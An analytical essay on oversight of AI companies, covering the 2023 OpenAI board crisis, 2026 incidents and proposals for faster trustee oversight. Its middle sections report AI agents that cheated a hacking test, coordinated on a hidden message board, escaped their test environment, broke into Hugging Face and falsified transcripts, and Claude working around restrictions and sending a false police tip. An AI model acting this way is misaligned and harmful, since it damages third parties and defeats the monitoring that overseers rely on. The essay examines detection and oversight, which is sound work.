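Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath before the jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected the exhibits and that they are only a partial record. They probably make Altman look worse than a complete record would.

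### From Thursday night to Tuesday night

Most of the times below come from GeekWire's reconstruction and are Californian.

| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Directors tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 | Altman hears at noon and the board publishes a statement at once; Brockman, who loses his board seat, resigns within hours, and several researchers follow |
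| Saturday 18 | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, prepares a new subsidiary to house Altman and his colleagues |
| Sunday 19 | Talks about Altman's return fail; Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, replaces Murati; overnight, Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman |
| Monday 20 | Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threaten to leave |
| Tuesday 21 | Altman, the directors and Microsoft discuss a new board; at about 10 p.m. OpenAI announces his return |

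The dismissal therefore lasted about 106 hours. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that by the second day, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. The directors never completed enforcement, one of the three delays. They could appoint a chief executive, but hardly anyone at the company would follow their choice.

### A year of doubts and a 52-page memo

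The directors had been worried for a long time, and they learned some of the most important facts by accident. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. After people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's startup fund worked, he emailed colleagues to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it.

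Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from McCauley's deposition in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He misrepresented whether a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that safety board's review.
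- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He wrongly claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.
- He wrongly claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Murati testified that Altman had made the last of these claims to her and that it was untrue (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

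Sutskever turned these doubts into a case for dismissing Altman. In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said the three outside directors had asked him for a memo, and he sent them 52 pages accusing Altman of persistent lying. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He sent it in a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

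Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. For some of that time, then, a lack of votes held up the decision, and a chief executive can influence who sits on the board. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert. The candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. In April 2023 Altman also suggested that D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest, although Toner thought the conflict fell well short of the limit the directors had agreed on.

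The evidence was also weaker than 52 pages might suggest. Sutskever had taken Murati's word for much of it. He had not spoken to several of the people he named because, he said, it didn't occur to him. He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or look at their personnel files, according to Lopatto (2026). Secrecy was a reason not to warn Altman, but the directors could have quietly checked at least some of the claims against documents.

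### Why the directors gave in

According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter on Monday threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* gives a later figure of over 750, so the workforce must have been larger than 700, but on either count nearly everyone signed. The signatories included Murati, who was listed first, and Sutskever, the two people who had supplied the directors with their evidence.

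Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Its lawyers had the subsidiary's paperwork ready by 8:25 on Saturday evening, about 32 hours after Altman lost his job, and the staff letter cited Microsoft's assurance of a job for everyone. Buying out employees' shares would cost an estimated $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's, which is more than $30 million per employee. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

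*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted to keep the team together and stop it from going to a competitor. He may well have been telling the truth, because an offer to hire everybody put pressure on the directors even without a demand.

Employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares in a planned sale to investors. TIME put the company's valuation at more than $80 billion, which the company could hardly have kept after a mass departure. The sale gave employees a reason to want a quick return to normal, but it should also have made them reluctant to quit and miss it. Microsoft's plan to match what they were owed removed most of the financial risk of leaving. Nobody can tell how many signed the letter for the money and how many out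 of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

The directors had no successor who could hold the company together. Murati had less than a day's notice and soon wanted Altman back. Fortune (2026) reported that when he texted to ask how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Shear came from outside and had no time to win anyone over. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have run the combined company. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks ended within days because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

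They also gave almost no **explanation**. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and Nadella testified that he never got a more specific reason. *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* reports that Shear then ruled out a disagreement over safety as the reason, which left employees guessing why Altman had been fired. The directors may have kept quiet partly because specific examples would have identified Murati as a source just as she was taking over. If so, choosing her made the firing harder to defend.

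At one meeting, executives warned the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed and withdrew his support for the dismissal in order to save the company, although he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which her answer would be right. Her remark was unpopular, but a board that will never risk the company can be defeated by anyone who credibly threatens it.

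Even without Sutskever, the three outsiders had a majority of the four remaining directors, so they could lawfully have held out, but they negotiated instead. Altman, whom the board had dismissed for misleading it, helped choose the directors who would oversee him next. He and Microsoft's executives went through a list of possible directors by text message, and he then proposed a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but testified that the board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire.

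### Was the structure or the board at fault?

Many people concluded that nonprofit control itself had failed. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described a nonprofit "firewall" that could not withstand the power of money. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under strong profit incentives. If they are right, better directors would also have lost, because an investor with enough money can always offer to hire the staff.

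The legal structure worked as its designers intended. Nobody overturned the dismissal in court, and the directors had no duty to put investors' profits first. But they lost the support of the people they needed to run the company, perhaps more because they were poorly prepared than because they lacked power. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, who had helped to set the dismissal in motion, said the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and Nadella called the episode "amateur city", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported.

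Some of the criticisms would be hard to act on in an emergency, because a full inquiry takes time and consulting investors or hearing the chief executive's side gives him warning. But the directors could have found a willing successor and drafted a convincing explanation before they voted, and neither would have slowed them down on the day. A small board with no staff of its own might find it hard to do this secretly, but it would probably be easier than running a company whose employees were about to leave.

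After the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. One reason, he told TIME, was that directors chosen by the company's trust still owe duties to shareholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. If he was right, those duties could also keep the trust's directors from dismissing a dangerous chief executive.

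### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement was accurate, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor said the old directors had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed (OODAloop, 2024).

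This account is largely right that the crisis was a poor test of safety oversight, because the directors were not trying to stop anything dangerous. Nobody accused Altman of building a secret system or planning to seize power. The board failed to remove him permanently for a lack of candour, but it might have succeeded with evidence of something worse.

Trust and safety were more closely linked than the summary suggests. Four of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety reviews or the missing safety expert. She testified that the directors had "real doubts" about what the chief executive was telling them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors doubted that Altman would tell them if a product were unsafe, though they may not have thought that any particular product was. Trustees facing serious misconduct would probably start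 with a similar suspicion. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, if that was what had happened.

The review's independence is also in question. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, whom Taylor had known for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, complained that the law firm had not told the public what really happened. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the full report.

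### When AI does most of the work

OpenAI's employees could overrule the board because the company could not run without them. At a company where AI does most of the work, a threat to leave would do less to rescue a chief executive, which would help trustees. But trustees could also rely less on employees to restrain a chief executive by refusing to take part in misconduct. These two changes would probably not happen at the same time.

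Automation would only slowly weaken employees' power to rescue a dismissed leader if nearly all of them joined the revolt. If the 670 signatories had left OpenAI, about 30 of its 700 employees (4%) would have remained, far too few even if AI had allowed the company to operate with a quarter of its staff. Automation would help trustees sooner in a less united revolt. If only half of the employees left, a company that needed a quarter of them could carry on, provided the right people stayed.

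The power to restrain could disappear much earlier, because a leader only needs enough people for one project. Suppose that each engineer on a secret project has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that the trustees hear from at least one is

*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%* with 50 engineers, but only *1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%* with three.

These numbers are invented, and real engineers influence one another, but they show how a company could become able to run a secret project with three people and many AI agents long before it could survive losing most of its staff. At that stage trustees would have lost many of their sources of warning, while a walkout could still defeat them. In 2023 the directors' case came from two senior insiders, including Murati, who took screenshots as evidence. If AI did the work, there might be no insider to collect such evidence.

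Employees' loss of the power to rescue a dismissed leader matters most in an open dispute where the leader is popular and the evidence against them is weak, as at OpenAI. Automation would help trustees in such a dispute, as long as the AI systems followed the new chief executive's instructions. The trustees could dismiss a leader for a good but complicated reason without having to persuade hundreds of employees within days.

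In a case of secret misuse, automation would hurt trustees more than it helps them. Few employees would threaten to resign for a leader if they had seen proof that he was diverting the company's computers to seize power, so trustees would gain little from automation weakening that threat. They would lose a great deal if nobody could refuse to do the work or report it. A decisive AI advantage would be most dangerous in this kind of case, so automation probably makes the trustees' job harder overall.

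If the AI systems were loyal to the leader personally, neither effect would matter much, because employees would have little hold over either side.

Outside partners could become more important as models improve. In 2023 Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology, but it needed the company's researchers to carry on their work. A partner with similar rights to a much more capable model, and the data centres to run it, might need to hire only the dismissed chief executive and a few colleagues, because the model could do the rest of the work. Trustees might then face the same ultimatum from an investor, even if they had stopped worrying about a staff walkout.

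As of late 2026, this is still mostly a question about the future, because OpenAI's agents need human help so often that a staff walkout would hurt the company.

### Altman did not try to keep the systems

Altman fought his dismissal by persuasion and negotiation. McCauley and other directors heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Such calls would have made the new leadership's job harder, but they did not stop it from giving orders. Altman did not try to keep control of OpenAI's systems by force or deception, for example by locking the new management out of the company's accounts or taking a copy of the model weights.

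He had little reason to, because he was winning without it. The case therefore doesn't show how long it would take to recover data centres from a leader who refused to hand them over, and it provides no evidence that such a leader would fail. From Friday noon until a replacement was announced on Sunday night, the acting chief executive wanted Altman back. He asked her for an update by text message, but a leader with worse intentions could have asked her for much more.

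## Incident records of 2026: what overseers knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. The records of this and a few smaller incidents are the best available evidence of how long an AI company takes to detect an incident.

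The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that may include impossible tasks. Many looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They left one another notes in Artifactory, the service from which they installed software, and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

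### Ten weeks from the first note to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first note | No known sighting |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | At about this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
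| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert went off; responders traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | Responders found the intrusion, took Artifactory offline and fixed the flaws they knew about |
| 7 and 8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | The company restarted its tests; no known sighting |
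| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known sighting |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked whether it had lost any data |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off about odd use of internal credentials |
| 20 July | | Responders linked the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI therefore learned of its role nine days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later also seemed unrelated at first. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI would probably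 have made the connection eventually without Hugging Face's announcement, but it helped that Hugging Face had already done much of the investigating.

Nine days is the shortest measure of the delay. The agents posted their first note 69 days before OpenAI understood what had happened, and for about 55 of those days someone at the company had already seen part of the problem. Perfect monitoring from the start would have saved about two weeks, while perfect escalation of what people had already seen could have saved nearly eight weeks.

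*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. News of the late-May sighting did not reach the people who needed it. In June the responders understood quite a lot, including that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. In July they treated the crash as a security breach, repaired it and restarted testing two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the events mainly as a security issue. Security engineers will patch a vulnerability they find, but may not ask why hundreds of agents were trying to exploit it.

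These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A company that tests hacking tools sees a lot of hacking, and one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This helps explain why nobody panicked in June, but it also means staff had got used to events that trustees would have wanted to hear about.

Some employees had worried about monitoring well before the attack. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two of them told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, adds that the two employees saw no extra safeguards afterwards, and includes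 the company's reply that it takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that similar warnings go back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

The two employees' emails complained about weak monitoring. Trustees who read them would have learned that the company might not notice if agents misbehaved, but not that agents were already misbehaving. However, the emails went to executives, who could choose whether to pass the warning on.

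### Faster alarms, and nine days to shut everything down

OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. It has since tightened its monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors it used in its review when it already knew what to look for.

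Under the new rules, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could cut the staff's detection time from weeks to about an hour. But the alerts go to security and research staff, so trustees would still have to wait for somebody to tell them.

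The clean-up also gives evidence of how long enforcement takes. Responders began stopping the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July they had locked down the weights and reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

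Even with management, engineers and outside experts cooperating, OpenAI needed nine days from 20 July to find and stop every known version. Most of the danger had probably passed within the first day or two, once responders had stopped the tests and cut off their network access. A new chief executive searching for a secret project's models without help from the people who ran it would probably need longer.

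### When did the Safety and Security Committee hear?

The public still does not know whether anyone told the SSC before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said that day that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls, which suggests that the committee knew by then, but it did not say when the briefings began. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. According to the August technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and the remedies went through the company's safety governance, which includes the SSC.

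Not For Private Gain (2026) said in September that it was unclear whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or played any part in the decisions that followed. It asked OpenAI to explain this in the company's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October. As of early December, no answer is public.

The committee probably did not know about the message board. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, and part-time trustees are unlikely to have been better informed. If the committee first heard on 20 or 21 July, that was about ten weeks after the first note and eight weeks after the first sighting.

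If somebody had phoned the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, on 5 July, he would have had three days before the agents got back online and six before they broke into Hugging Face, which is enough time for a committee to insist that tests stay off. But the caller would probably have told him that engineers had found the problem and were fixing it, as they believed.

OpenAI's outside reviewers could not settle the question either. METR and Redwood sent three researchers, who spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the review. It could also redact any non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. These terms are reasonable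 for studying how the agents behaved, but trustees would need a different investigation to learn why nobody had called them.

State officials seem to have been no quicker. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI announced the incident, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that they had "recently become aware" of it. California's attorney general, who has a formal agreement with the company and regular meetings with its staff, did not sign the letter.

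### Two formal delays and no known staff

The SSC has used its power over releases. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. He said its questions and requests for data had held up releases many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is good evidence that trustees can slow an AI company down without meeting resistance. Dates and reasons would make it stronger, because a two-month delay over a dangerous capability would show more than a two-day delay over missing paperwork.

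A release review would not have caught the model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. An internal prototype comes without the deadline, set of documents and obvious moment to ask questions that a planned launch gives the committee.

OpenAI's management also stopped a release itself in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the model had not quite met the company's standard. The company's head of safety systems said it was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding the limits of its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that a private company should not make such decisions by itself. He calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", so it is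 better evidence of management's caution than of the committee's influence.

The committee does not appear to have its own staff. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI, found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people for grant-making and general operations. In September the Foundation also had no chief executive. Staff could be helping the committee without any public announcement, but the company could easily have corrected the impression by naming them.

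The 27 June alert came on a Saturday. A committee of part-time directors with no staff could hardly have known about it unless someone at OpenAI chose to tell them. Even one full-time investigator with access to the incident log might have asked on Monday morning why the test was still running. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the committee, could ask the same question, but he is also part-time.

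The Foundation board's independence is also a problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, notes that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors sit solely on its board. Not For Private Gain adds that two recent additions to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large customers of OpenAI, though this need not stop them from asking it hard questions.

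Since November, the company has also hosted outside assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If the committee can talk to the assessors without going through management, they could partly make up for its lack of staff.

### Quieter cases at Anthropic

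Anthropic's incidents did less damage and took longer to come to light. In October 2026 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

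In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. The delay itself did little harm, but it is a useful comparison with the nine days at OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed a serious attack on its own servers and announced it, whereas the police had no reason to examine another bad tip closely. When an incident has no obvious victim, the company has to find it itself, and the same would be true of a secret project running on the company's own computers.

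Trustees can also get a report on time and still learn too little from it. In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. Anyone who relied on the August report would have waited about three months for the correction, which came only after METR had spent weeks inside the company. The understatement may have been an honest mistake, but it would still have misled trustees.

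Anthropic's redactions to METR's own assessment stop outsiders from fully checking the correction. The company's reason for the redactions is that the evidence could help competitors, but that reason does not apply to the LTBT's four trustees, who could read it in confidence if Anthropic showed it to them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trustees, but the company publishes that report only once a year.

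### If management were hiding something

All these cases were accidents, and management had good reason to find them. OpenAI did not want its agents attacking another company. Its alarms went off, its responders were free to investigate, and the victim spoke publicly. Even so, the SSC seems to have needed about ten weeks to learn what had been happening.

Leaders who wanted to hide a project could remove most of those advantages. They could leave its computers outside the monitoring system, much as OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the hacking tests, though for ordinary reasons. They could tell responders that an alert came from authorised work, or limit the project to a few loyal people. They might also edit the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. A leader with full administrative control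 could do the same without hacking anything.

Deliberate misconduct might be easier to spot in one respect, because people understand it. The responders in June saw behaviour that few had seen before, and did not realise how serious it was. An engineer whose boss asks them to keep a project from the board knows immediately that something is wrong. This could cut detection time to a day if the engineer is willing to talk and knows whom to call.

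Ten weeks is therefore a rough estimate from a single case. OpenAI would probably detect the same kind of accident sooner now. Concealment by management would probably take longer than ten weeks to discover, unless an insider came forward.

### Who else an employee can tell

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some insiders who bypass management. Developers may not punish employees for reporting to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if the employees reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. That roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also protects reports to a person with authority over the employee and to certain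 colleagues who can investigate.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer on a secret project might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law does, however, protect employees who report suspected crimes to the government. The engineer might also struggle to explain how diverted computers could lead to 50 deaths.

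Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees covered by SB 53. They must share these reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. That exception is valuable because it stops an accused chief executive from being among the first to read the complaint. But a report made just after a quarterly update could go unshared for nearly three months, longer than OpenAI took to connect its agents to Hugging Face.

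The internal channel would also work better at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's trustees are directors of the company and would receive the reports in that role. The LTBT's trustees are not directors, so they would see the reports only if the directors they had chosen passed them on.

Incident reports are a weaker check on leaders because management files them. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline starts at discovery, so it doesn't make companies find incidents sooner. The public can also report incidents to the office, which at least gives insiders another way to report them.

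The Hugging Face attack may not have counted as a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require somebody to be hurt. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scoring system during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue for or against applying this category. The state keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders can't easily learn whether OpenAI filed one.

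Internal models get less attention in other rules too. A developer can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own published safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law largely covers models it deploys externally, while its older and stricter framework also covers internal ones. A bill in Congress has a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report loss-of-control events only if they happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors named the Hugging Face incident as an example when they introduced the bill, yet that incident began in a structured test. (The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.)

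None of these rules explicitly gives employees the right to go to the trustees. An OpenAI employee who called a trustee on the company board could reasonably claim to have told somebody with authority over them. It is less clear that the LTBT's trustees have such authority, since they do not manage the company. An Anthropic employee who called one of those trustees might therefore have less protection under SB 53 than one who called the attorney general.

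## Proposals for faster oversight, and their costs

Bank regulators can take control of a bank from its managers in a morning, and no foundation or trust has come close to doing the same with a company. Several proposals for AI companies borrow from banking, so this section first looks at how regulators act this quickly and where they are still slow.

### How regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank

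On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many Californian start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for about $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement, and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. By Monday the bank was open again under a new chief executive.

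The FDIC could move this fast because of powers it already had. When it takes over a failed bank, it immediately acquires all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, so it did not have to replace a board or argue about who was in charge. Courts generally can't hold up its work. It has permanent staff who run failed banks, and it kept the bank's own employees by offering them 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Regulators also had years of accounts and examination reports to start from.

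Supervisors were still late. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank improve its risk management, and had not finished when the bank failed. American law requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but this bank counted as well capitalised until it failed, because its capital figures left out losses on bonds it meant to keep.

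The regulators needed about a day to decide and enforce, after more than a year of doing too little about problems they had partly found. Trustees with excellent data could make the same mistake. Their job would also be harder, because a chief executive diverting some computers would not produce a warning as obvious as depositors trying to withdraw $42 billion.

### Staff and data of the trustees' own

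The simplest way to shorten detection time is to give trustees a few technical employees who can read the company's records without asking management. Forethought recommends that AI companies log and review internal use of their systems, and tell trusted outsiders who is using the systems, for what and with how much computing power. It has officials, legislators and auditors in mind, but trustees are an obvious addition. These employees would need to work for the trustees, on a budget that management could not cut. They would also shorten decision time, because they could explain an odd log entry on the day it appeared.

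No AI company appears to have adopted this. OpenAI's SSC seems to have no staff, and three or four investigators would cost very little by industry standards.

Leaders could evade the investigators by narrowing what the records cover, or by running a project on machines that never appear in them. Trustees would want at least one source that management does not write. A cloud provider's invoice or an electricity bill might show that the company is using far more computers than its logs account for, though it wouldn't show what a project is for.

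### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies did.

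Anthropic acted on this fairly quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices by October. The consulting firm Accenture is also to provide evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI also has outside assessors, and companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

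Critics doubt that evaluators can supervise a company that hosts them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Funding is also a problem, because Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, despite saying that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

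Evaluators can shorten detection time without the legal authority that, as Gyges rightly notes, a bank supervisor has and METR lacks. They need only to see what is happening and report it. If Anthropic's leaders sent the evaluators away, the trustees would know the same day that something was wrong, provided the evaluators could contact them directly. Anthropic can redact what METR publishes, but METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. A direct, unredacted report would be much better for trustees. The arrangement would also be more secure if management needed the trustees' consent to end it.

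### Triggers and waiting periods

Trustees can act faster by agreeing in advance that certain events will pause certain work without a new vote. AI companies' safety policies already have something like this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and Anthropic says in *Voluntary commitments* that it will add safeguards when its models reach them. However, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 is actually a commitment.

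Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and experts can honestly disagree. METR, for example, had doubts about Anthropic's July models even though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. A management team with something to hide could keep disagreeing for months. Trustees would do better with triggers that need little judgement, such as an evaluator losing access, a log going blank for an hour, or the start of a very large unregistered training run. These would miss some kinds of misuse, as the capital trigger missed Silicon Valley Bank's losses, so trustees would still need the power to act without a trigger.

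A waiting period instead gives overseers more time to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that the law should limit how fast AI can improve itself. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that a regulator could extend the wait under the proposed law.

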